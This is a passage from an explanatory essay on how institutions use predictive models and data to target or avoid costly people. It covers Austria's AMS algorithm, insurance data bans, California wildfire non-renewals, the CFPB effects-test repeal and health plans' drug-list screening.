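In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned the AMS system from January 1, 2021, the day advisers would have had to start using it, unless the AMS found a proper legal basis by then. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. The EU's Court of Justice later ruled, in a case about credit scores, that a score can itself be an automated decision if it largely determines what someone else decides. In 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned the lower court's decision and sent the case back because the lower court had not established how much the AMS score would guide advisers.

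On September 1, 2025, the lower court again ruled for the AMS, reasoning that advisers made the final assessment and could override the score. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still try an extraordinary appeal. The AMS had already deleted the entire system in the fall of 2020, losing work worth about €2.5 million, and its head said it would not revive the project. The courts dealt only with data protection, so nobody knows whether the system would have helped unemployed people more than advisers do on their own.

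### Doubts about prediction itself

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan argue that changing what a model predicts does not solve the problem, because it is not legitimate to make decisions with serious consequences for people by predicting their individual futures. Liu and colleagues, who include all four, argue that an accurate model may not lead to better outcomes and that a model that works in one place may fail in another. Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients. Liu and colleagues also argue that predictions can make a system that is short of help look well run, when it would be better to provide more help.

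*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) examines when an agency gains more from adding capacity than from improving its model. Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off fifth of a population. It has enough staff to check on a fifth of the people, and its model explains 25 percent of the variation in how people fare. If outcomes and errors are normally distributed, the agency will find about 44 percent of the worst-off. A model that explains 45 percent of the variation would raise that share to 54 percent, while keeping the old model and hiring enough staff to check on 40 percent of the people would raise it to 69 percent. The extra staff increase the share found by about 2.4 times as much as the better model does, so they are the better investment unless they cost more than 2.4 times as much.

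Being able to check on more people usually helps more than better prediction when a model is moderately accurate, as most are. Better prediction helps more if the existing model explains almost nothing, or if the model is nearly perfect and the agency can check on about as many people as it wants to find.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues then trained a model on the records of German job seekers, about 15 percent of whom stayed unemployed for more than a year. It explained 15 percent of the variation in how long people were out of work. If an employment office checked on the 10 percent of people with the longest predicted unemployment, it would find 28 percent of those who stayed unemployed for more than a year. To find 75 percent, it would have to check on about 40 percent of all job seekers. A much simpler model that fits on a single sheet of paper found only 1 to 8 percent fewer of the worst-off.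 None of these figures measure whether the office can help the people it finds.

### How people choose without a model

Defenders of prediction reply that the alternative may be worse. An agency that can't help everyone must choose whom to help, and without a model it relies on fixed categories, the order of applications, luck or staff judgment. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Johnson and Zhang, which found that the rules for allocating housing vouchers mixed old ideas about who deserves help with preferences for local residents and concern for people's health, and were not designed to achieve any particular result.

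The hospital data give this reply some support. Doctors had the final say over who joined the care program, and 19.2 percent of the patients who enrolled were Black. That is statistically indistinguishable from the 18.3 percent that a random choice among patients with similar scores would have produced. If the hospital had picked the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each level of the score, 26.9 percent would have been Black. So a better model would have corrected much more of the bias than the doctors did. But the doctors worked from a list that the flawed score had helped to produce, so these figures do not show how they would have chosen without it.

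Experience elsewhere is mixed. New Jersey reduced its reliance on judges' discretion in 2017 by introducing a risk score for people awaiting trial. The number in pretrial detention has since fallen by 67 percent, but Liu and colleagues warn that it is hard to separate the effect of such scores from that of wider reforms. Many US cities adopted a standard questionnaire to decide which homeless people should get housing first, partly to replace first-come, first-served lists. Later evaluations found that it could miss how vulnerable some people were and led to worse outcomes for some groups, and its developer said cities should phase it out.

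### When the deployer still gains from avoidance

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that flagging someone by mistake does no harm. That is reasonable if the person is offered training, but not if the institution wants the person gone, as the president of Mount St. Mary's did.

The effect of the model of very expensive patients can depend heavily on who uses it. Suppose the plan with a million members receives a flat $10,000 for each of them. It would gain $7.3 million by enrolling the 500 people with the highest scores in a care program, if the assumptions about the program are right. It would gain at least $77 million by losing all 500, because it would give up $5 million in payments but avoid more than $82 million in costs. Maisog and colleagues designed the model for care management, but they also consider it suitable for "a strictly financial setting". They chose the $250,000 threshold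 because many reinsurance policies, which insurers buy to protect themselves against very large claims, start to pay at that amount.

Reinsurance weakens a plan's incentive to help patients, as does having a payer share extreme costs. If the reinsurer pays everything above $250,000, a program that cuts a patient's costs from $414,000 to $352,000 saves the plan nothing, but the plan would still gain $240,000 by losing the patient.

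Changing what the model predicts would not remove a health plan's temptation to avoid expensive people. In Obermeyer and colleagues' experiment, the 3 percent of patients with the most predicted illnesses accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the group selected by the cost model. Such a plan could therefore use a model of need and still identify patients with nearly three-quarters as much total cost. It could also train a second model on the same data to predict cost.

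Paying a plan by diagnosis makes avoiding sick people less attractive, but it does not always give the plan a reason to help them. Gina's five illnesses would bring the plan a high payment, and she costs little because she rarely sees a doctor. The plan has no reason to get rid of her, but it profits from her going without care. If a nurse persuades her to see a doctor regularly, the plan loses money unless the extra visits prevent enough hospital stays to cover their cost. Obermeyer and colleagues found the same gap between illness and spending among Black patients, so a plan that acted on a better measure of their needs might have to spend more on them.

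An institution with a financial interest in costs can still use predictions to help costly people rather than avoid them. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study, the hospital bore some of the risk of high costs under its patients' contracts, and it used its predictions to offer extra care. Predicting a better target than cost would have changed who got that care. But the study followed only existing patients, so it cannot show whether the hospital discouraged anyone from becoming a patient.

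## The case for forbidding some data and some refusals

Changing how an institution is paid, or what its model predicts, still leaves it free to decide whom to accept. Some critics want the law to limit that freedom. They argue that institutions should not make certain predictions, or should not act on them, even if the predictions are accurate and profitable.

Helveston (2016), in *Consumer Protection in the Age of Big Data*, lists eight interests that insurers' use of data affects. Two of them, actuarial fairness and loss prevention, are reasons to use more data. He thinks unrestricted use threatens the other six, which are autonomy, non-discrimination, justice, overall welfare, privacy and good faith. For example, if cover depends on what people buy or post online, insurers gain power over how their customers live. Customers can't easily escape this by shopping around, because insurers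 behave much alike and people need many kinds of insurance. Helveston would leave commercial insurance largely alone, but for policies sold to individuals he favors community rating, official review of policy terms and a ban on profiling customers.

A better payment formula would not address most of these concerns. Someone who avoids a genetic test for fear of insurers misses what it could have told them, even if no insurer ever asks about it. But every legal restriction leaves institutions some other way to avoid people.

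| Rule | Example | What an institution can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on an input | US health insurers may not use genetic information | Predict the same cost from other data |
| Limit on prices | California must approve home insurance rates | Refuse people who cost more than the price |
| Duty to accept everyone | US health insurance for individuals | Leave the area or redesign the product |
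| Duty to explain or test | US lenders must give reasons for refusing credit | Give the true reason and refuse anyway |

### Replacing a banned input

In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer charge men and women different prices. Suppose that young men cost a car insurer £1,200 a year, young women cost £800, and a person's job has no effect on their driving. If 95 percent of plasterers are men and 95 percent of dental nurses are women, plasterers cost an average of £1,180 and dental nurses £820. An insurer that prices by occupation instead of sex would charge plasterers £360 more than dental nurses, close to the £400 difference between men and women before the ban. A woman who works as a plasterer would pay £380 more than she did before.

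A model trained without data on sex will give weight to occupation, even if nobody at the insurer intends it, because occupation now helps predict claims. McDonald (2015), in *Indirect Gender Discrimination and the "Test-Achats Ruling"*, examined British car insurance quotes and found signs of this effect among young drivers, whose risk differs most by sex. Prices for these drivers rose in male-dominated jobs relative to female-dominated ones. The quotes don't show whether insurers were deliberately trying to infer sex. A regulator could ban the use of occupation too, but combinations of other permitted facts can also reveal sex, as they can reveal race in mortgage lending.

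Credit-based insurance scores are a harder case. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) found that using them raised the predicted risk of Black drivers by an average of 10 percent and of Hispanic drivers by about 4 percent. But the scores also predicted claims within each racial group, and only a small part of the increase occurred because they acted as a proxy for race. Banning them would therefore narrow the gap mainly by making insurers ignore a real predictor of claims. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts do not let car insurers use credit history. Supporters of such bans can still argue that a missed loan payment shouldn't raise the price of someone's car insurance.

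Data on driving itself is more closely connected to accidents. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a large US insurer that offered drivers a chance at a discount if they agreed to temporary monitoring. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, and those who accepted became 30 percent safer while monitored. If drivers really have a choice, requiring their consent would preserve this benefit, which a complete ban would lose. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting driving data without proper consent and selling it to companies whose reports insurers used to set prices and deny cover. The settlement barred General Motors from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

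### Genetic tests in life insurance

The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 stops health insurers from using genetic information to decide eligibility or premiums. It does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Some states go further. Since 2020, Florida has barred insurers from using genetic test results in all three, unless a doctor has diagnosed a condition. In the United Kingdom, insurers have agreed with the government to ask for predictive test results only for Huntington's disease, and only for life cover above £500,000.

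A ban on asking for test results does not hide the risk if insurers can still ask about family history, as they can in Britain. Each child of a parent with Huntington's disease has a 50 percent chance of inheriting it. Suppose 100 such people apply for life insurance, 50 of them carriers, and 20 have taken the test, 10 with negative results. If those 10 volunteer their results, the average risk among the other 90 rises to about 56 percent. If all 100 take the test and everyone who tests negative reports it, the insurer can infer that the 50 who report nothing are carriers. To prevent this, the law would have to stop insurers from using negative results as well as positive ones. People who had tested negative would then have to pay for a risk they don't have.

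Insurers object that people who learn they are at high risk will buy a lot of cover. Zick, Mathews and colleagues (2005), in *Genetic Testing for Alzheimer's Disease and Its Impact on Insurance Purchasing Behavior*, followed 148 healthy people for a year in a randomized trial. Those who learned that they carried a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's were almost six times as likely to change their long-term care insurance as people who did not receive their results. There was no significant difference in purchases of life insurance. The trial was small, but it suggests that the danger to insurers depends on the type of insurance. Alzheimer's often leads to years of expensive care but has less effect on when people die.

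### Deleting default records in Chile

The closest thing to an experiment with banning an input is a 2012 Chilean law that made credit bureaus stop reporting past defaults for 2.8 million people, about a fifth of adults. In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, the economists Liberman, Neilson, Opazo and Zimmerman (2018) used bank records and the deleted data to estimate how each person's predicted default changed. They then compared borrowing by people who now looked safer with borrowing by those who now looked riskier.

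Hiding records of past defaults can make people who have never defaulted look riskier. Suppose a bank has ten applicants with low incomes and short credit histories. Eight have never defaulted and have a 5 percent chance of doing so. Two have defaulted before and have a 30 percent chance. Without the default records, the bank sees ten similar people with an average risk of 10 percent. This helps the two who defaulted but makes the other eight look twice as risky as they are.

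This is roughly what happened. People whose predicted risk of default fell borrowed 11.8 percent more, and people whose predicted risk rose borrowed 6.4 percent less. The gains went mostly to poorer people who had defaulted, and the losses mostly to poorer people who had not. Total borrowing fell by 3.5 percent. Zimmerman told Chicago Booth Review, in *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable*, that "policies that restrict information hurt the kinds of people you intend to help".

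The evidence is strong on who borrowed more or less, but it is less certain whether the deletion did harm overall. The researchers estimate that it did, but they judge the value of a loan by people's willingness to borrow, and some people may be better off with less debt. A society might also decide that people who have defaulted deserve a second chance even if that leaves others worse off.

The United States removed public records other than bankruptcies, such as court judgments over debts, from credit reports in 2017. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* found that people whose records were removed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later. Their credit limits rose by 6 percent, and so did their card debt. As in Chile, people with clean histories lost out if they resembled people with bad ones. Among people who had never had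 a record, credit shifted away from groups in which such records had been common.

### From price limits to refusals in California

Home insurance in California shows how a limit on prices can lead insurers to refuse people. *Last Resort Insurance* (Taylor, Turland and Weill, 2025) describes the rules in force in 2019. An insurer that wanted to raise its overall rates by 7 percent or more faced extra public scrutiny at its own expense. It had to base its charge for catastrophes on average losses over at least the past 20 years, even if it expected worse fires in future. It also could not pass on the rising cost of reinsurance.

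As under community rating in health insurance, an insurer that cannot charge enough for a risky house is better off refusing it. The owner can then turn to the FAIR Plan, an insurance pool that the state requires private insurers to run for people who cannot find cover elsewhere. Its policies usually cost more and cover fewer kinds of damage.

After record fires in 2017 and 2018, insurers stopped covering more than 200,000 homeowners, 61 percent more than in earlier years and mostly where the fire risk was high. They partly blamed the price rules. But according to United Policyholders' *Is this the solution to California's soaring insurance prices due to wildfire risk?*, Allstate, Farmers and State Farm also cited a modeled wildfire score in their rate filings as the basis for not renewing policies. These filings are better evidence of avoidance than the pattern of lost policies alone.

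Since 2019, California has barred insurers from refusing to renew homeowners' policies because of wildfire risk for one year after a declared emergency in or next to their ZIP code. Taylor and colleagues compared ZIP codes that bordered a fire and came under the ban with neighboring ones just outside the protected area. Insurers dropped fewer customers during the protected year, but non-renewals rose by at least 80 percent the year after.

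The ban also affected places it did not cover. In those where the insurers most exposed to the ban had a large share of the market, companies became more likely to stop writing policies, though they kept more of their existing customers, and FAIR Plan enrollment rose sharply. The ban's effect on enrollment inside the protected areas is less clear. Taylor and colleagues estimate in their introduction that the plan gained 100 policies in these areas, but in their abstract they report no discernible effect on participation.

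This is good evidence about the ban, because whether a house fell just inside or just outside its boundary depended largely on chance. It is weaker evidence about the price limits, which applied throughout the state and so left no comparison group. The claim that the price limits caused the earlier refusals rests on the economic model, the timing and what insurers said.

Poor information may also have contributed. Suppose ten houses look identical to an insurer with a crude fire map, but five cost $1,000 a year to insure and five cost $3,000. If the insurer charges everyone $2,000, a rival with a better model can win the owners of the safer houses by offering $1,500. The first insurer then loses $1,000 on each house it has left. An insurer that foresees this will charge $3,000 from the start, and if the state allows only $2,500, it will leave. *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate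 Change?* (Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues, 2024) compared California insurers' prices with the fire risk of individual properties and found a pattern consistent with this. The insurer with the most detailed data raised its prices in line with risk, while others raised them faster than risk or stayed out of dangerous areas. Forbidding detailed fire models could therefore make cover harder to get.

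### Duties to accept everyone

The most direct remedy for refusal is to ban it. Under the Affordable Care Act, US insurers that sell individual health coverage must accept every applicant during the enrollment period, a rule known as guaranteed issue. They may vary premiums only by age, tobacco use, area and family size, which is a form of community rating. They can charge the oldest adults up to three times as much as the youngest, and smokers up to 1.5 times as much as others. Insurers can still leave a county or choose benefits that deter costly people, so the law also uses risk adjustment to move money toward insurers with sicker members.

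A duty to accept everyone applies only to companies that stay in the market. California requires car insurers to sell to drivers with good records. In 2022, while insurers were waiting for the state to approve higher rates, Geico closed its sales offices there but continued to sell online. Like the cuts to Medicare brokers' commissions, the closures show a retreat from the market but not selection by risk. LAist reported that Allstate and then State Farm stopped writing new home policies in the state.

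In 2023, California's insurance commissioner announced an arrangement that offers insurers more freedom over prices in exchange for covering more risky homes. According to the California Assembly Committee on Insurance's *Residential property insurance images* (2026), insurers may use catastrophe models to set rates if they agree to reach a market share in communities with high fire risk that is at least 85 percent of their statewide share. A company with 20 percent of the state's market would need 17 percent in those communities. The target applies to whole areas, so an insurer may still be able to choose the safest houses within them. In February 2026, the commissioner suggested that most of the benefits would take another three to five years to appear. The FAIR Plan grew from 242,440 residential policies in September 2021 to 642,010 in September 2025, according to MoneyGeek's *Private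 Home Insurers Are Exiting 46 of California's 58 Counties*.

### Aerial images and the duty to explain

Insurers also drop homeowners because of photographs taken from aircraft, drones and satellites. Software searches the images for damaged roofs, overhanging branches and undeclared swimming pools or trampolines. This is cheaper than sending an inspector, and no one has to climb onto the roof. But owners often learn of the pictures only when they get a non-renewal notice. A former Farmers agent told the Wall Street Journal that the company had relied on images two or three years old, and that in one case shadows had been mistaken for overhanging branches.

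The evidence of mistakes comes mainly from individual complaints. The San Francisco Standard interviewed more than 25 homeowners who had received non-renewal notices, and reported that insurers were citing roof damage that did not exist. The Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *Shapiro Administration Urges Insurers to Properly Use Aerial Imagery and Verify Damages* reports that the images disputed in complaints often showed only discoloration, streaking or other cosmetic problems. These cases show that errors happen but not how often, because owners with badly damaged roofs have less reason to complain.

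Several states have told insurers to check what the images appear to show. Connecticut Insurance Department's *Consumer Advisory* (2026) explains that an insurer in the state needs evidence of material damage that makes a claim more likely, and must give the owner 60 days' notice with a clear reason. The North Carolina Department of Insurance encourages insurers to let owners see the evidence and make repairs before losing their cover. A California bill, AB 1559, would give owners the right to request an in-person inspection. As amended in April 2026, it would also stop insurers from dropping anyone because of an image more than 180 days old, unless an inspector had recently confirmed the problem.

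Verisk, a company that supplies both aerial images and fire models, opposed a nearly identical bill in 2025. It argued that California takes at least 150 days to review a catastrophe model, so the images used to build one would be too old by the time insurers could use the model. The California Assembly Committee on Insurance replied that the bill regulated insurers, not Verisk, and that insurers had not raised this concern. Insurers' trade groups had dropped their opposition after negotiations. The 2026 bill nevertheless lets companies use old images to develop approved models, but requires up-to-date images when they score a particular house.

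Such rules help owners whom an insurer has misjudged, but they do much less for owners whose houses really are likely to burn or whose scores depend on things they can't change. Ernst Bentsen, a homeowner in Washington State, told The Spokesman-Review that his insurer, Pemco, dropped him after 21 years although he had "done all the right things" (*How wildfire risk scoring puts WA homeowners in insurance jeopardy*). Pemco said it had cut less than 1 percent of its home coverage in Washington and Oregon to balance its overall risk. Such an explanation can be honest and still give the owner nothing to correct.

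### Tests for unequal effects

US lenders must also give refused applicants specific reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination by race, sex, age and certain other characteristics. For almost 50 years, the regulations under the act also recognized an "effects test", known as disparate-impact liability. A lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if a neutral practice harmed a protected group more than others and the lender couldn't justify it. Lenders could still refuse people who were likely to default. But if two models predicted default equally well and one turned away far fewer Black applicants, a lender had a legal reason to choose that one.

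The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these regulations, removed the effects test in April 2026. It concluded in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the act's wording forbids only intentional discrimination. It also worried that lenders trying to avoid liability under the test would consider race when designing their policies, or give up on useful innovations. Industry groups added that lenders already have every incentive to lend to people who will repay, and that using a proxy in order to discriminate remains illegal.

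Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. Critics replied that intent is hard to prove, especially when an AI model makes the decision, and that the CFPB had given no example of lenders favoring a group to avoid liability. The industry's point about incentives is only partly convincing. A lender gains nothing by turning away people who would repay, but it may not spend money looking for a fairer model that is no more profitable. One commenter who supported the rule raised a more serious objection to the effects test, saying there was no clear evidence that the test had improved access to credit.

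The change took effect on July 21, 2026. Fair-housing groups and two firms that test lending models are suing to overturn it, but they did not ask the court to suspend it while the case proceeds. The two sides will exchange written arguments until January 12, 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, and some states have strict lending laws of their own, so National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* is too broad in reporting that banks will no longer have a legal duty to test their AI models for accidental bias. Lenders must also still give reasons for a refusal.

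Colorado has moved in the opposite direction. A 2021 law bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other characteristics. The state set detailed rules for life insurers in 2023 and extended them to car and health insurers in 2025. The rules require companies to document their models and check them for unfair results. Companies usually have no record of their customers' race, so to run these checks they have to estimate it from names and addresses. That is why some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still make such estimates after the effects test was gone. According to the Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog, over half the states have adopted a model bulletin from the association of state insurance regulators, or something close to it, which asks insurers to monitor their AI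 systems and the vendors that supply them.

Systems that assess people's creditworthiness, or assess their risk and set their prices for life and health insurance, count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act. Suppliers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Banks and insurers that use them will have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027. They do not apply to home or car insurance.

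## Whether health plans act on predictions of who will cost them money

Most of these rules assume that institutions will avoid costly people if nothing stops them. Economists have tested this assumption most thoroughly in health insurance, where they have to look at how plans treat the people they have an incentive to avoid. Bad treatment may have another cause, so the strongest evidence would be a record of an insurer deciding to keep those people out.

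### How a drug list can sort people

Insurers in the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces, where people buy their own coverage, have to accept everyone, but they can make a plan unattractive to costly people, which is called service-level selection. *Scope and Incentives for Risk Selection in Health Insurance Markets* lists narrow networks, waiting times and prior approval requirements as ways to do this. Researchers have looked most closely at lists of covered drugs, which insurers have more freedom to design than most other parts of a plan.

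A health plan's drug list sorts drugs into tiers. Patients usually pay a small fixed amount for a drug in a low tier and a percentage of the price for one in the top tier, called the specialty tier. Geruso, Layton and Prinz (2017), in *Screening in Contract Design*, estimate that an expensive drug for multiple sclerosis could cost a patient about $100 a month in a lower tier and more than $1,000 in the specialty tier. A plan can also require patients to get its approval for each prescription or to try other drugs first. Marketplace plans had to cover at least one drug in every class, but the rules did not specify which tier it had to be in.

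Drug tiers, like copayments for home care, can sort people because those who are ill know what they will need. Carey (2013), in *Government Payments and Insurer Benefit Design in Medicare Part D*, gathered evidence of this among people on Medicare. Most drugs treat a single illness, and one earlier study ranked people by their drug spending and found a correlation of 0.83 between their ranks in consecutive years. The insurer only has to predict that it will lose money on people who take a certain drug. It doesn't need to know who is ill or to score any individual.

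### Playing the part of a profit-seeking insurer

Rose, Bergquist and Layton (2017), in *Computational health economics for identification of unprofitable health care enrollees*, asked how well an insurer interested only in profit could make such predictions. They defined a person's unprofitability as

*U* = *C* − *C̄* × (*S* / *S̄*)

where *C* is what the person costs in a year, *C̄* is the average cost in the market, *S* is the person's risk score and *S̄* is the average risk score. Everything after the minus sign is the plan's revenue. Rose and colleagues assume that each plan charges a premium equal to the average cost, and that insurers with healthier members pay transfers to insurers with sicker ones.

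If the average cost is $5,000, a member with three times the average risk score brings the plan a $5,000 premium and a $10,000 transfer, for a total of $15,000. If this member costs $18,000, their unprofitability is $3,000. A member with half the average score brings in $2,500. If they cost $1,000, their unprofitability is −$1,500, so the plan earns $1,500.

The researchers started with about 7 million people who had employer coverage in 2012 and 2013. From these they selected 2,006,216 who resembled marketplace customers in age, sex, region, hospital stays and spending. Their models used 239 yes-or-no facts about each person's drugs, such as whether the person took a drug in a particular class and whether that drug was generic. They left out age because the payment rules already account for it.

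Rose and colleagues did not choose one prediction method in advance. They used an ensemble, which combines several models:

1. They divided the data into ten parts, trained 15 models on nine of the parts, and had each model predict unprofitability in the tenth. They repeated this until every person had 15 predictions from models that had not used that person's data.
2. They found the weighted average of the 15 predictions that came closest to people's actual unprofitability.
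3. They retrained the models on all the data and combined them using the same weights.

Each of the 15 models paired one of five methods, ranging from ordinary regression to a small neural network, with one of three sets of inputs. One set had all 239 facts, one had 44 broader ones, and one had about ten that a selection procedure picked.

The ensemble accounted for 4.6 percent of the variation in unprofitability among people outside its training data (cross-validated *R*²). When the researchers tried to predict a made-up outcome unrelated to the drugs, the figure was 0.0 percent, so the 4.6 percent is not an artifact of the method. An insurer would not need the whole ensemble, because a single regression did almost as well.

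It would not need all 239 facts either. The best model using only the ten selected ones kept about 75 percent of the ensemble's predictive power. Two of the ten recorded whether a person took certain generic or over-the-counter drugs. The other eight were drug classes, including antivirals for HIV, drugs for multiple sclerosis and three kinds of antibiotics. The researchers had set the selection procedure to include HIV and multiple sclerosis drugs regardless of the data, because these treatments are so expensive.

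Rose and colleagues find it encouraging that drug use predicts little of what the payment formula misses, which suggests that risk adjustment removes much of the incentive to avoid people. They are still concerned, because even 4.6 percent is more than one would want to see. About 30 percent of the people had no drug spending, and drugs made up less than a fifth of total costs. Many other drug classes predicted losses about as well as the selected ones, so a regulator could not solve the problem by protecting a few drugs. Medicare requires its drug plans to cover certain classes, including HIV drugs, but a plan can comply and still put those drugs in an expensive tier.

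A model with a small *R*² can also be worth a lot of money to an insurer. Unprofitability had a standard deviation of $15,617, so a well-calibrated model that explains 4.6 percent of the variance makes predictions with a standard deviation of about $3,300 per person per year. An insurer could not exploit all of that predicted variation with a single drug list.

The study measures an incentive, not what any plan did. Ellis and Fernandez (2013) give a similar warning in *Risk Selection, Risk Adjustment and Choice* about earlier simulations of what plans could earn by rejecting unprofitable people. Those simulations show how large the incentive is, but not that plans could earn the money.

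### Marketplace drug lists

Geruso and colleagues compared incentives of this kind with the drug lists that insurers actually used. They calculated how much patients taking drugs in each of 220 classes would cost a marketplace plan and how much revenue they would bring in, including payments from a temporary reinsurance program that covered part of very large bills. Revenue roughly matched cost for most classes, even when the patients were very expensive, though in some classes the gap was large.

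| Average per patient per year | Takes a vasodilator for angina | Takes a drug in the class that treats multiple sclerosis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the plan | $24,000 | $61,000 |
| Plan's revenue | $25,000 | $47,000 |
| Plan's result | +$1,000 | −$14,000 |

The researchers then examined the 2015 drug lists of 501 marketplace plans, which covered 10.2 million people. Because a plan may restrict a drug for good medical or financial reasons, they compared these plans with about 3,200 employer plans. Employers that insure their own workers do not compete for healthy customers, but they also have to decide which drugs are worth the money.

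Invented figures show how the comparison works. Suppose plans restrict the following shares of drugs:

| | Patients who break even | Unprofitable patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer plans | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Marketplace plans | 40% | 80% | 40 points |

Marketplace plans are stricter overall, and both kinds of plan are stricter about the drugs that unprofitable patients take. Subtracting the gap between the two kinds of plan on other drugs from their gap on these drugs removes both effects and leaves a difference of 30 points.

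In an earlier version of their 2019 paper, Geruso, Layton and Prinz looked at the 5 percent of drug classes whose patients were the most unprofitable. Marketplace plans were about 30 percentage points (about 70 percent) more likely to put a drug in these classes in the specialty tier, require approval for it or not cover it. The published version also concludes that plans distort coverage of these drugs in a way that fits an attempt to screen customers. Pfizer, which benefits when plans cover drugs generously, helped fund the research but had no right to review it.

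Some details also suggest screening. Plans restricted even cheap drugs and generics if the people who took them were unprofitable for other reasons, such as hospital stays. Within an unprofitable class of drugs, the relationship between unprofitability and restrictions was strongest for the most popular drugs, which customers are most likely to look up.

### Payments that fell behind the cost of treatment

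In 2006 Medicare began paying its separate drug plans according to members' diagnoses. It based the payments on cost data from 2000 and 2002 and kept the payments for each diagnosis steady until 2011. Meanwhile, new drugs made some illnesses more expensive to treat, and generics made others less expensive. Carey (2017), in *Technological Change and Risk Adjustment*, used these changes to show that insurers covered drugs for profitable diagnoses better than drugs for unprofitable ones.

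In a 2013 draft, Carey estimated that each new drug lowered the profit on a diagnosis by about $35 and each new generic raised it by about $25. If Medicare had paid $10 more for a diagnosis, copayments for its drugs would have been over $7 lower, although plans would have covered hardly any more of those drugs. In total, people with unprofitable diagnoses paid at least $1.5 billion extra in copayments, or about 9 percent of what members spent. This in effect subsidized people with profitable diagnoses.

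A plan might charge more for a drug simply because the drug costs more, so Carey also calculated the profit on each diagnosis without counting that drug. The results were broadly similar. *A Time to Harvest* found that when Medicare revised the payments between 2010 and 2011, insurers lowered copayments for diagnoses whose payments went up. This is strong evidence that plans respond to how much they earn from a diagnosis. It also means that a payer can improve patients' coverage by correcting its payments.

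### HIV drugs

The best-known accusation of service-level selection concerns HIV. In the 2015 article *Using Drugs to Discriminate*, Jacobs and Sommers examined how 48 marketplace plans in 12 states covered a common class of HIV drugs. According to the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law center at Harvard, a quarter of the plans put every drug in the class in the most expensive tiers, which Jacobs and Sommers call adverse tiering. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Study finds some insurers still discriminating against certain patients* that patients in these plans paid an average of $4,892 a year for each drug, while patients in other plans paid $1,615. Half of the adverse-tiering plans also had a separate deductible for drugs, compared with 19 percent of the others.

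Jacobs and Sommers argue that the aim could not have been to influence which drugs people take. A plan that wants patients to switch to a cheaper drug makes that drug cheaper for them. If every HIV drug is expensive, patients gain nothing by switching drugs but have a reason to choose another insurer. The argument is good, but it leaves open another innocent explanation, which is that a plan might raise charges on a whole class of drugs just to recover some of its costs.

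The figure of one in four plans comes from 12 states, not the whole country, and six of those states came from a complaint that had already accused insurers there, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Health insurers may be using drug coverage to discriminate* (2015). A trade group for insurers also objected that the study covered only "silver" plans, the most popular type. The International Business Times reported that all the insurers named in the complaint later cut what patients paid for HIV drugs, and that one capped the charge for each of four drugs at $200 a month. These cuts show that the insurers could afford to charge less, at least once they were under public pressure, but they don't show why the insurers had charged more.

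### Medicaid births in Texas

Plans can also drive costly members away by giving them worse care. Kuziemko, Meckel and Rossin-Slater looked for this in Texas, where Medicaid moved pregnant women and infants, county by county, from state-run coverage into competing private plans. The plans received fixed payments, and births to Black mothers cost nearly twice as much as births to Hispanic mothers, so a plan would gain if Black mothers went to a competitor.

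The abstract of their 2013 working paper, reprinted in PNHP's *Insurers game risk against each other*, reports that the gap in infant mortality between Black and Hispanic babies grew by 42 percent after the change. Black mothers' prenatal care worsened relative to Hispanic mothers', and Black women had fewer births and more abortions. The researchers suggest that women may have had fewer children because of poor care, or that plans may have discouraged births in high-cost groups. PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for a single public insurer, regards the study as proof that plans push expensive patients onto their competitors.

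This is the most serious harm any of these studies found, but the evidence that plans intended to lose Black mothers is weaker. A plan that cut everyone's care to save money, regardless of who left, would probably also harm mothers with the greatest medical needs the most. In either case, the plans wouldn't have needed a statistical model, because average costs differed so much between the two groups.

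### Cost control and competitive pressure

Cost control is the most plausible innocent explanation for restrictive drug lists, since insurers use them to steer patients toward cheaper drugs, prevent waste and make patients share the cost of expensive treatment. Geruso and colleagues' comparison with employer plans controls for much of this, because a drug that is wasteful in one kind of plan is usually wasteful in the other. Employers may also have more reason to keep a sick worker healthy than an insurer whose customers can leave after a year. But that difference would not easily explain why marketplace plans are strictest with drugs for patients whose costs most exceed what the payment formula provides.

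Competition can also produce these drug lists even if no insurer sets out to avoid sick people. Suppose each of five plans has 20 members with multiple sclerosis and loses $14,000 on each member, or $280,000 in total. If four of the plans restrict the drugs and all 100 patients move to the fifth, that plan loses $1.4 million. It will probably restrict the drugs too, or leave the market. Geruso and colleagues describe the pattern as the result of market forces that no single insurer controls.

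An insurer in this position may be reacting to losses it has already had, like the Dutch insurer that withdrew its plan for women expecting to give birth. The studies of drug lists therefore show that plans respond to how profitable groups of patients are, but not whether the plans learned this from a predictive model, from their accounts or by copying a competitor. The difference matters little to a patient who can't afford the drug, but it means that a regulator who restricts predictive models might not change the drug lists.

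### Members' own choices

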